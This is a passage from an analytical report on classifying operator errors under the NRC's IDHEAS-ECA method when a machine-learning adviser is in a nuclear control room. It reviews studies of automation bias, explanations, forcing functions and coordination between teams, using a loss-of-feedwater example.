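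One objection to dropping failure of understanding is that the NRC's examples of understanding include diagnosing problems and assessing a plant's status from indirect information. Someone or something still has to infer that the plant has lost heat removal, and displaying that inference doesn't make it a measurement. There is also a precedent in the feedwater case, where the NRC counted failure of understanding even though FR-H.1 gives the crew exact limits for level and pressure, which leaves them much less to work out. An adviser that makes diagnosis easier could lower the probability of the failure mode, by softening attributes, without removing it from the analysis.

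The comparison with the boiling margin is also weak, because engineers can check the boiling margin formula for any temperature and pressure but can't check a learned diagnosis for every state the plant might reach. In a design like Cho and Lee's, the operator is supposed to catch a wrong diagnosis, so the task includes integration, because the operator has to compare the diagnosis with the plant.

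The objections to dropping the mode are stronger when the adviser leaves the decision to the crew. An analyst could fairly drop the mode only if the procedure has the crew act on the display without checking it and the PRA includes a wrong display as a separate event, as it might a failed sensor. The model would then still include the probability of a wrong diagnosis. Without that event, the error probability falls only because the analyst has stopped counting an error.

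### Doctors with wrong machine diagnoses

Medical researchers have done much of the work on how often people believe a wrong diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggested BI-RADS category was right for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the suggestions. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 suggestions wrong.

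A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on the same brain scans, once with AI findings and once without. Some of the findings were false alarms. The researchers counted how often readers rated a scan as unremarkable.

| Readers | Mammograms: correct when the suggestion was right | Mammograms: correct when it was wrong | Brain scans: rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans: rated unremarkable with a false AI finding |
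|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but the very experienced readers completely resisted wrong suggestions only in the smaller one, where each percentage comes from 30 readings. The mammography figures compare how radiologists did with right suggestions and with wrong ones. They had a suggestion for every image, so the figures don't show how they would have done alone, and part of the gap may come from right suggestions improving their ratings.

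*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system. The wrong suggestions also made up 30 percent of the main set, and a plant would be unlikely to install an adviser with that error rate. A lower error rate could have raised or lowered the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists followed. It might have raised the share by giving them less reason to become suspicious.

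*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with conventional resources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

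The physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent on a score for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors lowered performance only in the cases that contained them, the differences in those cases were about twice as large, roughly 28 and 37 points. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

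The researchers planted the errors, so the model's age matters little compared with the differences between the trial and a control room. The physicians had about 12 minutes per case, much like the feedwater crew, but a written case doesn't change while someone thinks about it. In the control room, the levels keep falling, so the evidence against a wrong diagnosis grows every minute. Operators also have colleagues and a procedure that lists what to verify, which should make them harder to mislead. But doctors diagnose patients all the time, whereas most operators will face a total loss of feedwater only in a simulator. The trial's most useful lesson for a plant is that training in AI's weaknesses and the freedom to ignore the advice did not prevent the harm.

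### Diagnosis aids for nuclear plants

The nuclear experiments are closer in setting, but they mostly measure how much a working aid helps. Besides the Halden and Sassen studies, Lee and Seong (*Experimental Approach to Effect Estimation of Decision Support Systems*, 2007) had 17 graduate students in nuclear engineering identify leaks and pipe breaks on a small plant simulator. One aid organized the alarms, and another listed possible faults with a certainty figure for each.

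Over eight events, the students made an average of 0.88 diagnosis errors without help, 0.65 with the fault list, 0.59 with the alarm aid and 0.47 with both. The alarm aid, which offered no diagnosis, did about as well as the fault list, and the difference of 0.06 errors among 17 people means little. Lee and Seong called their scenarios relatively straightforward, and the simulator had only twenty indicators.

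Lee and Seong did not test a wrong fault list, and the reported results from Halden and from Sassen and colleagues are about the benefits of an aid. These studies therefore do not show how often licensed operators believe a wrong machine diagnosis. An analyst who needs that rate has to borrow one from medicine or from the spacecraft experiment, in which people at least diagnosed a technical system with an agent that was sometimes wrong. The medical rates are too high to assume that the rate for operators is negligible, but the settings are too different to supply a value.

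### Whether explanations help

Designers often hope that an adviser's explanation will let operators spot its mistakes. *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* (Shin and Lee) presents a model for nuclear plants that explains its diagnosis and shows operators how trustworthy that diagnosis is, so that they can judge when it is wrong.

In the spacecraft experiment, each participant completed one session with explanations and one without. Performance, trust, awareness of the situation and confidence were all higher with explanations. Trust also failed to track accuracy, so an explanation could make a poor adviser more persuasive as well as a good one more useful. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) then compared two kinds of explanation from an agent called Daphne in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* Basic explanations expressed the likelihood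 of a diagnosis in words, and advanced ones gave numbers and detailed justifications. People did worse on every measure when the diagnosis was uncertain, but advanced explanations improved performance most in those cases.

Results with written arguments are less encouraging. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reviews earlier work in which text supporting an AI system's answer caused overreliance, because people believed plausible explanations without closely checking whether they were accurate or logical. The paper proposes giving such explanations only when a user's trust is low, hypothesizing that this would reduce underreliance without increasing overreliance as much. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a related concern that fluent and assured language may convey more confidence than the output deserves, though the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

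These findings are compatible if the effect of an explanation depends on its content. A likelihood score and a detailed justification can show how weak the evidence is, while a text written to support an answer gives the reader only reasons to accept it. In the feedwater case, a list of reasons for the wrong diagnosis would begin with the false flow reading, which the gauge would confirm. The explanation would accurately describe how the software reached its answer but would make the mistake harder to see.

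A list of what should happen next if the diagnosis is right would be more useful. Lee and Seong's fault list showed students the expected symptoms of any fault they selected, taken from operating procedures. A list of expected symptoms would show the feedwater crew that steam generator levels should recover once auxiliary feedwater is running, and the crew could see that the levels were still falling. Lee and Seong did not test whether showing the symptoms helped people reject a wrong diagnosis.

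Research on how to display an adviser's confidence to nuclear workers was at an early stage in mid-2025. Yamani and colleagues were testing whether colour-coding the confidence of a language model's output changes people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. They were extending the work to compare university students with employees of Idaho National Laboratory. They noted that nobody had studied how the particular risks of running a nuclear plant affect trust in language models.

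## Decisionmaking: accepting, rejecting or checking a recommendation

A crew that knows what is wrong with the plant still has to choose what to do. In the feedwater case, FR-H.1 already specifies the action, so the crew faces what the NRC calls a go/no-go decision. Crews face wider decisions when they must choose among several options, change an existing plan or develop a new one because no procedure fits.

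Suppose the hypothetical display also recommends a step. It shows "start feed and bleed" when it is right and "continue the reactor trip procedure" when the flow sensor has stuck. The crew now has to decide how to respond to the recommendation as well as to the plant.

### The six processors with a recommended step on the screen

At DM1, the crew decides how it will make the decision, including who is responsible for what, how to combine people's judgments and who approves the result. Nuclear plants settle most of this in advance. The shift supervisor carries out DM2 to DM6 using the procedures, and the other operators assist. A machine-learning adviser has no role in this arrangement until the plant's owner defines one. If nobody is assigned to judge the recommendation, each operator may assume that a colleague has already done so.

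At DM2, the supervisor manages the goals and the criteria for meeting them. Under FR-H.1 the crew has two goals, restoring feedwater and starting feed and bleed at the limit, and the danger is pursuing the first for too long. A recommendation also serves a goal, which the software's developers chose. In the formaldehyde plant experiment of *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, part of the adviser learned by trial and error to keep readings close to their set points. An adviser trained only this way would probably rate feed and bleed poorly, because opening the relief valves moves coolant pressure away from its normal value.

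At DM3, the supervisor gathers data for the decision. People fail here when the data are incomplete, unreliable or of unclear origin. Because the screen shows a recommendation beside the readings it is drawn from, an operator might count the flow gauge, the diagnosis and the recommended step as three independent reasons to stay in the trip procedure, when all three come from one stuck sensor.

At DM4, the supervisor decides. The NRC draws on research into how experienced people decide under time pressure, which found that they consider the most typical solution first, imagine carrying it out, and move on to another only if it seems unsatisfactory. They look for a solution that is good enough rather than the best one. A recommended step is likely to be the first solution the supervisor considers, so it only has to seem good enough to be accepted. People who have seen an action work before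 can also be overconfident that it will work again.

At DM5, the supervisor evaluates the decision by imagining how the plant will respond. The usual errors are forgetting an alternative, predicting the response wrongly and misreading the procedure. A bare recommendation gives the supervisor little help with any of these. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) argues that when people are very unsure of their own answer, a finished recommendation does little to improve their understanding, so they have little choice but to rely on it. A forecast of the steam generator levels under each option would be more useful.

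At DM6, the supervisor communicates and authorizes the decision. Authorization protects the plant only if the supervisor has a reason for it other than the recommendation. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control room agent that estimates the operators' error probability with IDHEAS-ECA while they work and requires human approval when the risk passes a threshold. Because the risk calculation includes the operators' predicted mental load, the agent would tend to require approval when they are overloaded. The protection would then depend on whether an overloaded operator can still refuse a bad step.

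### What each option costs

An operator who sees a recommendation can accept it, reject it or check it first. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss from following wrong advice, d the chance that checking reveals the error, and C the cost of the delay. An operator who accepts the advice expects to lose p × L. An operator who checks pays C every time and still loses L when the advice is wrong and the check misses it, so the expected loss is C + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the better choice when

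p × L × d > C

This assumes that a check never leads the operator to reject correct advice, and that a crew that finds the error still has time to act.

In an example with invented numbers, the advice is wrong 5 percent of the time, always because of the flow sensor. Following wrong advice loses 1,000 units. Rejecting right advice loses 100, because the crew can still reach the right step through the procedure, but later. Each check loses 5. Comparing the advice with the steam generator levels reveals an error 80 percent of the time. Comparing it with the flow gauge never does, because the gauge and the adviser use the same sensor.

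| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Accept | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 |
| Reject | 0.95 × 100 = 95 |
| Check against the levels | 5 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 15 |
| Check against the flow gauge | 5 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 55 |

Checking against the levels is best, since p × L × d is 40 and the loss from the delay is 5. Checking against the flow gauge is worse than not checking.

The result also depends on which p the operator uses. Accepting without a check is better only if the advice is wrong less than once in 160 times. Suppose the adviser has been wrong in 0.5 percent of routine trips, and the operator applies that record to the loss of feedwater. Then p × L × d is only 4, and skipping the check looks sensible. The operator has made the comparison correctly but with an error rate from the wrong kind of event. C changes too, because a delay does almost no harm while the crew has time to spare and a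 great deal once it does not.

People seem to respond to the effort of checking a recommendation, though nobody expects operators to calculate it in an emergency. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem oneself. Pilots in the research behind *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* said they would not trust AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. Their position is reasonable only if they can tell which recommendations need a review.

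### Accepting advice without having formed a view

IDHEAS-ECA assesses failure of decisionmaking on the assumption that the crew has understood the situation correctly. An operator who accepts a recommendation straight away may not have formed any understanding of the situation. For example, the operator may have read "continue the reactor trip procedure" and continued without concluding that the plant is in an ordinary trip.

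The decisionmaking mode therefore doesn't fit this operator. Failure of understanding fits better, since the task called for a diagnosis and the operator made none. Understanding is also the earlier function, so the method's rule about order favours it. But most of the limits the NRC lists for understanding, such as choosing the wrong data or keeping a mental model that should be discarded, describe someone who is trying to work out what is happening.

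Choosing the understanding mode can overstate the human error probability, because the IDHEAS-ECA formula counts the task as failed whenever any of its functions fails. This is a fair approximation for a crew without an adviser, which will seldom pick the right action if it doesn't know what is wrong. But a crew that has an adviser can succeed without a diagnosis by following a correct recommendation. If crews skipped the diagnosis in 20 percent of events and the advice was wrong in 5 percent of those, they would fail in this way in 1 percent of events, but an analyst who counted every skipped diagnosis as a failure would enter 20 percent. The analyst could enter 1 percent instead, but the human error probability would then depend on how often the software is wrong.

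*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes "metacognitive offloading", in which clinicians stop judging for themselves whether the reasoning behind an AI output is adequate. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organization, argues that the same change happens in nuclear regulatory review when reviewers routinely see AI output before forming their own judgment. The change is gradual and hard for the reviewers themselves to detect.

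An experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses suggests that people can be strongly inclined to accept AI advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that each participant used vital signs and laboratory results to rate their concern for ten patients from 0 to 10. Some conditions added an AI prediction of an emergency, AI annotations of the relevant data, or both. Compared with no AI help, accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 percent, and the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100 percent. A fall of that size presumably means that participants were more worried about the stable patients than about those in danger. The annotations had little influence, even when they did not support the prediction. The evidence against the wrong advice was on the same screen, so a lack of information cannot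 explain why people followed it.

Many experiments on reliance would not detect an operator who never forms their own judgment. *Adjust for Trust*, for example, asks participants for an initial decision, shows them the AI's answer, and looks at the cases where the two differ. Overreliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people switch to, and underreliance is the share of right AI answers that they don't switch to. The definitions are clear, but the procedure makes everyone commit to a judgment first, which a control room display does not.

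### Rejecting right advice

Rejected advice is much easier to classify. Suppose the crew has read the levels, knows the plant has lost heat removal, and sees "start feed and bleed" on the display. The crew waits because the operators expect the auxiliary pump to start at the next attempt or dislike releasing coolant on purpose. IDHEAS classifies this as a failure of decisionmaking because the operators understood the plant's state but chose the wrong action.

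The error fits the processors well. A crew that puts restoring feedwater ahead of feed and bleed has set the wrong priority at DM2. A crew that trusts the pump because it started last time shows the overconfidence that can impair DM4, and it wrongly predicts how the pump will respond at DM5. The same crew could make these errors without an adviser, because correct advice only repeats what the procedure already requires.

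If the operators reject the advice because they wrongly believe that auxiliary feedwater is running, their error is one of understanding.

### How often people rely too much or too little

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores as a multiple of the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an analysis that AI agents carry out and keep updating, found the same pattern in studies that were almost all new.

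| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| AI systems | mostly not generative | generative only |
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure for 2026 comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers audited the automated work on only 30 papers at each stage. The 2026 analysis also would not cover a diagnosis classifier like the one in Cho and Lee's design, so the 2024 figures remain the closer match for some advisers.

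In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, which tested how well people spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. Participants would have scored 73 percent by accepting every answer, so they lost more by rejecting right advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice. In another experiment, on classifying birds, the AI was also right 73 percent of the time, but people alone scored 81 percent and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. Across the 2024 analysis, people with AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

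If the same holds in a control room, operators will use an adviser well on events they know and badly on the rare events where they need it most. The averages cannot show whether this is true, because results varied widely between experiments and none of the pooled figures describes licensed operators. The comparison with people alone is also more relevant to a risk assessment, since the plant will have a crew either way.

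Some studies measured errors separately for cases where the advice was wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested the wrong label, tutors were wrong 66.0 percent of the time and the public 75.5 percent, so expertise helped by only about ten points. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* reports that overreliance rose with repeated use, even when people had only short sessions spread over a longer period. This is relevant to operators, who might use an adviser for years.

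### Forty-seven people and a simulated plant

The formaldehyde plant experiment by researchers at the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and other institutions resembles a control room more closely. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* reports 47 participants in total but lists 23 without the adviser and 25 with it, which makes 48. They were graduate students in chemical engineering, and each worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes.

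The adviser showed the cause of a fault, a shortened procedure and often an exact value for a control. Participants acknowledged a suggestion before following it, and the box showing the suggestion blinked whenever it changed. The adviser combined two models. The developers built one from expert knowledge, and it calculated a range for the control. The other learned by trial and error and calculated a single value. If the value fell outside the range, the display showed only the range. This check takes none of the operator's time, although it would not catch an error that both models shared.

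Participants with the adviser reacted and recovered faster and set the controls closer to the written procedure, but the plant did about as well without it. Their accuracy fell and their reported workload rose during the alarm flood, when the recommended values changed too quickly to follow precisely. The paper's abstract and conclusion describe better situational awareness with the adviser, but the questionnaire results contradict this.

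The researchers also found that participants with more industry experience tended to prefer the written procedures, while those with the least favoured the adviser. One experienced participant worked from the procedures, took longer, set off more alarms and had a worse outcome than a participant who followed the advice closely. Yet the experienced participant later gave the adviser the higher trust score of the two, perhaps recognizing in hindsight that its advice would have helped. This compares only two people, but it suggests that a questionnaire about trust may not predict what an operator will do.

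Because the advice was treated as correct throughout, the experiment can show only the harm from rejecting it. Larger departures from the suggested values were associated with slower recovery.

An older experiment tested an aid for choosing a procedure, a task closer to the feedwater crew's decision. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* reports that Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students a system that identified the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time each fell by 25 percent, and accuracy rose by 18 percent.

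### Getting people to check

Designers have tried to make checking part of the task with cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt quick acceptance, for instance by making people record their own answer before they see the AI's. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for a similar purpose. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure reliance, lists forcing and second opinions among the measures with positive effects. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

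Ghosh and colleagues then tested forcing questions on plans, which resemble a recommended procedure more than a single answer does. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another to predict what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and added no mental load. Asking both questions did not help further and may have done harm. Participants nevertheless thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so operators' preferences may be a poor guide to which question to use.

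Other results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The measures failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people still tended to follow wrong advice after answering reflective questions, but that showing them the AI's confidence helped them follow correct advice and resist wrong advice. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse. The students in Skitka's study also gained nothing from an instruction to verify every prompt.

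A fall in overreliance can also be misleading, because people who become suspicious of all advice follow less of the right advice as well as less of the wrong advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but none generally made people better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

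In the formula, a disclaimer raises the operator's estimate of p for every recommendation alike. A better design would raise d, the chance that a check finds the error, or lower C, the time and effort a check takes. For the feedwater crew, the question about assumptions could do both. If the display recommended continuing the reactor trip procedure, the operator would have to name the assumption that makes this step right, that auxiliary feedwater is reaching the steam generators. A list of expected symptoms beside the question, like the one in Lee and Seong's fault list, would make that assumption quick to check. Ghosh and colleagues tested the question on writing, so we can still only guess at its value in a control room.

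## Action execution and coordination between teams

After the feedwater crew decides to start feed and bleed, it still has to work the controls, which takes up most of its response time. Suppose that when the supervisor accepts the hypothetical adviser's recommendation, the display lists the steps in order, with this plant's switches and valves filled in and the current state of each. The operators still work every control themselves.

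### Five processors after a right decision

Under the NRC's rule about earlier functions, failure of action execution covers only errors in carrying out a right decision.

At E1, the operators assess what the plan requires, when to start and what counts as finished. IDHEAS-G lists several ways to fail at this step, including starting late, never starting and adding a step that the plan does not contain. At E2, they turn the plan into a script for the situation in front of them. If a relief valve does not respond, for example, they need another way to let coolant out. At E3, they settle who works which control, bring up the right displays and check that the conditions for starting hold. At E4, they carry out the script. At E5, they check the result, in this case by confirming that coolant is leaving the system, and adjust their actions.

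The analysis of a simple, routine action may need only E4. Feed and bleed needs more failure modes because its steps depend on one another.

Under the NRC's guidance, failure of action execution applies whenever the task requires someone to manipulate equipment, so an analyst cannot drop this failure mode even when a prepared list covers much of E1 to E3. The guidance is stricter about this failure mode than about failure of understanding.

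The assumption that the plan is correct is harder to apply when part of the plan comes from the machine-learning system. Suppose the crew correctly chooses feed and bleed, but the system's list of steps leaves out one of the relief valves. If the list counts as the plan, the plan was wrong and the error belongs to decisionmaking, where IDHEAS-G includes inadequate planning. If the list is only a script for carrying out the plan, the operators failed to assess or correct it at E1 or E2, and the error belongs to action execution. The NRC's text supports both readings. A workable rule is to classify the error as action execution when the list carries out the chosen action badly, and as decisionmaking when the list is for a different action.

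### Carrying out a list without checking it

An operator who follows a correct list without checking it will succeed, but with the faulty list will open too few valves and still see every line completed. The last defence is E5, which works only if the operator looks at the coolant flow and pressure instead of the list.

Computerized procedures, which some control rooms already use, pose a similar problem. An engineering standard divides them into systems that only display the text, systems that also use live plant data to check whether a step's conditions are met, and systems that can operate equipment as well. The adviser is closest to the second group, since it reads plant data but cannot operate equipment.

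*Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes a simulator study of the AP1000, a recent reactor design, in which Taylor and colleagues (2018) made the software misjudge procedure steps. The operators always checked the steps themselves but still sometimes missed the software's mistakes. Such mistakes may be especially hard to detect when the false indication matches what the operators expect. For example, a crew that has just opened a valve expects to see it open, so a false "open" indication would be easy to accept.

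Operators may also stop checking a tool's work. In a study at Halden by Bisio and Bloch (2023), a software tool carried out most of a routine procedure while the operator held a paper copy. Most operators first checked the tool against the paper, then put the paper aside once the tool behaved as expected. In a second round, the researchers let a group of operators become familiar with the tool together before the observations began, and none of them used the paper from the start. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that trust had built up faster, though the study was not designed to measure trust. Putting the paper aside did no harm because the tool worked, but the operators had given up an independent check after little experience with the tool.

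A list can also make crews less willing to depart from it when they should. Massaiu and Holmgren (2017) counted the times crews in complex simulated emergencies deliberately did something the current procedure step did not call for, and found that 67 percent of these departures had positive consequences. In IDHEAS-G, operators can err by adding a wrong step at E1 or by failing to adapt the script at E2. A prepared list would probably make the first error rarer and the second more common.

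Since the late 1990s, four French N4 reactors have had a system that selects the emergency procedure based on the state of the plant. Fernandes and colleagues report that Tasset and Labarthe (2000) saw signs of overreliance on this system, with operators accepting its recommendation when they were in doubt. But in a 1998 incident at Civaux 1, one of these reactors, the operators departed from the prescribed procedure to try to get a better result, and lost time.

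Fernandes and colleagues give no error rates for any of these systems, so their review is evidence that the errors occur but cannot be used to estimate their probability. The systems also predate today's machine-learning advisers, and software that composes a list from learned patterns could make mistakes that a fixed procedure would not contain.

### Confusing a proposed step with a completed one

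A line on the adviser's list could describe a step the adviser proposes, a step an operator has completed, or an action the plant's automatic systems have taken. Safety injection, for instance, starts automatically in some accidents, so an operator who misreads "safety injection: actuate" as "actuated" may assume it is already running and skip the step.

Colour can also confuse operators. The NRC notes that most people take green to mean "go" and red to mean "stop", but nuclear plants sometimes use red for equipment that is energized or has flow and green for equipment that is not. If the adviser puts a green mark beside each completed step, the mark for opening a relief valve could appear next to a valve indicator on which green means no flow.

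If a crew reads the cue, makes the diagnosis and chooses the response correctly, but an operator then misreads a display while carrying out the response, the analyst should count a failure of action execution. The error resembles a failure of detection or understanding because it leaves the operator with a false picture of the plant, but IDHEAS-G includes reading instructions, monitoring parameters and assessing the system's status among the mental processes of action execution. Unclear allocation of work between people and automation makes this confusion more likely and has its own weight in IDHEAS-ECA.

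The risk would be greater if the same screen also ran procedures that do operate equipment, because an operator used to watching the software open valves could wait for it to open these too.

### Working without the list after a long time with it

When the adviser fails, its users must know which procedure steps they have finished and what comes next. They do not have to take back control of the plant, because the adviser never has it. In the AP1000 study, some operators struggled to recall where they were in the procedure when the software stopped tracking their place or failed altogether.

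Hurlen and colleagues (2024) found a related difficulty with automation that acts on equipment. They interviewed and tested 19 people across five Nordic control rooms about the automatic procedure for starting up and shutting down a turbine. The operators found it difficult to understand what they needed to do if the automation stopped partway, and they reported surprises when changing from manual to automatic operation. A typical version of the procedure had about 6 sequences, 15 to 20 main steps and 50 to 70 smaller ones, so an operator who has only been watching has a lot to reconstruct when taking over.

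The NRC lists limits on action execution that help explain these difficulties. Motor skills fade with time, and memory of the remaining steps decays when attention is elsewhere. Practised actions become automatic only in conditions like those in which people learned them. An operator who has practised feed and bleed only with the adviser's list has learned to follow the list, and may be slow without it.

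A feedwater crew that started promptly has enough spare time to lose its place in the procedure for a minute or two, but a crew that has already used most of that time trying to restore feedwater does not. A paper procedure open at the right page would shorten the delay, but the Halden operators put their paper procedures aside.

### What separate teams do together

The fifth function, interteam coordination, begins when the control room crew needs help from people outside it. Suppose the supervisor sends operators into the plant to start an auxiliary feedwater pump by hand. At T1, the teams establish their roles and who has authority over whom. At T2, they collect, analyse and pass on information, such as a report that the pump's breaker has tripped. At T3, they maintain a shared picture, so that the people at the pump know how close the steam generators are to the 27 percent limit. At T4,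 they allocate people, equipment, water and electricity. At T5, they set common priorities and plan the joint work, including when to give up on the pump. At T6, they carry out the decisions and commands, and at T7, they verify the result and adjust if necessary.

The NRC limits this function to interactions between teams, and describes a team as a group of people whose tasks depend on one another and serve a common objective. Operators out in the plant generally count as a separate team from the control room crew because they may have their own objectives. Interactions within a crew belong to the other four functions, so a colleague's check that the right relief valve is open is part of E5.

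Restoring the pump is a different action from feed and bleed, for which the NRC did not need the fifth failure mode.

### Whether the adviser is a member of the team

One published proposal would apply the fifth function inside the control room by treating the adviser as a team member. It appears in the Nuclear AI Wiki, a set of notes compiled from six reports that Michael Hildebrandt of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology wrote in 2026. According to the wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA* page, the method's "teamwork" function is the natural place to extend the method to AI because it already models how crew members interact. The operator would deal with the adviser as a team member during every function. *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends adding AI-specific failure modes to the teamwork function, and *Report 5* makes the same case. All three pages draw on Hildebrandt's reports,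 so they represent a single position.

The notes contain two mistakes about the method. They use "teamwork", an older term from the NRC's 2016 literature review, and they cite NUREG-2199 as the source of IDHEAS-ECA, although that report describes a separate IDHEAS method for control room crews when the reactor is at power. The wrong source is minor, but the wrong name matters because the proposal depends on a function that covers interaction within a crew.

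There is a reasonable case for the idea behind the proposal. An adviser gathers data, reaches a diagnosis and reports it, much as a colleague might, and the crew's performance depends on how well the operators and the software work together. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, draws on a definition of teams that does not require every member to be human. It also says that a team's performance cannot be divided into the performances of its members. If that is right, an analyst who examines only the operator's mental functions could miss failures between the operator and the adviser, such as a failure to reconcile their conclusions.

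The proposal to treat a machine-learning adviser as a team member is hard to reconcile with the NRC's text. IDHEAS-ECA treats personnel as people, and sensors, controls and displays as systems. IDHEAS-G lists decision support systems and communication equipment among the resources teams use to coordinate, and a machine-learning adviser closely resembles a decision support system.

Even if the NRC accepted software as a team member, the adviser would be part of the control room crew, and its exchanges with the operators would still belong to the other four functions. The fifth function, coordination between teams, would apply only if the adviser were a separate team, which the proposal does not claim.

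Failure of interteam coordination also assumes that the people involved performed their other functions correctly. A crew that believes the adviser's wrong diagnosis has already failed at understanding, so an analyst who also entered a coordination failure would count one error twice. With an illustrative probability of 0.001 for each failure mode, adding the fifth term would raise the task's error probability from about 0.004 to about 0.005 without describing a new way to fail. Recording the error only as a coordination failure would avoid the double count, but it would put the error under the one function for which IDHEAS-G has no detailed failure modes.

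Xing and Chang, who helped write IDHEAS-ECA, have corrected the underlying mistake in an analysis written by a language model. For *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 apply the method to a ruptured steam generator tube and asked Xing and Chang to review the result. The model had also used the term "teamwork", which the reviewers replaced with "interteam coordination", adding that the response to a tube rupture typically needs no such coordination. They were not judging the idea of an adviser as a team member, but that idea depends on the term they replaced.

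A later paper, *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026), uses the correct name and cites the correct report. In its illustrative tube rupture, interteam coordination may apply if the action requires field teams, the supervisor or the technical support centre. Field teams and the support centre fit the NRC's boundary, but a supervisor in the control room does not, because the NRC lists exchanges between a crew's supervisors and operators as an example of what the function excludes.

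The proposal would therefore require changing IDHEAS-ECA, not just applying it in a new way. The National Academies' report offers some support for this, since it cites work implying that models of teaming need to be adapted when a machine joins the team. Until the NRC makes such a change, an analyst should place errors made with the adviser under the other four functions whenever the exchange stays within the crew.

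### Advice that travels from one team to another

The fifth function, coordination between teams, applies when people in one team read the adviser's output and people in another act on what they pass along. The clearest case is the technical support centre, where specialists gather during an emergency to assess the plant and support the control room. In an example from the NRC's IDHEAS-G, the support centre works out what is wrong and plans a response, managers at a separate emergency facility approve the plan, and the control room crew carries it out.

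Suppose the adviser's display is in the support centre and correctly shows a loss of heat removal. The specialists there understand the problem but do not call the crew, because they assume the crew has the same display. The error is in T2 (managing information) and T3 (maintaining a shared understanding of the situation), not in detection or understanding. The error would also be in T2 and T3 if the specialists did call but the crew took "prepare for feed and bleed" as an order to start.

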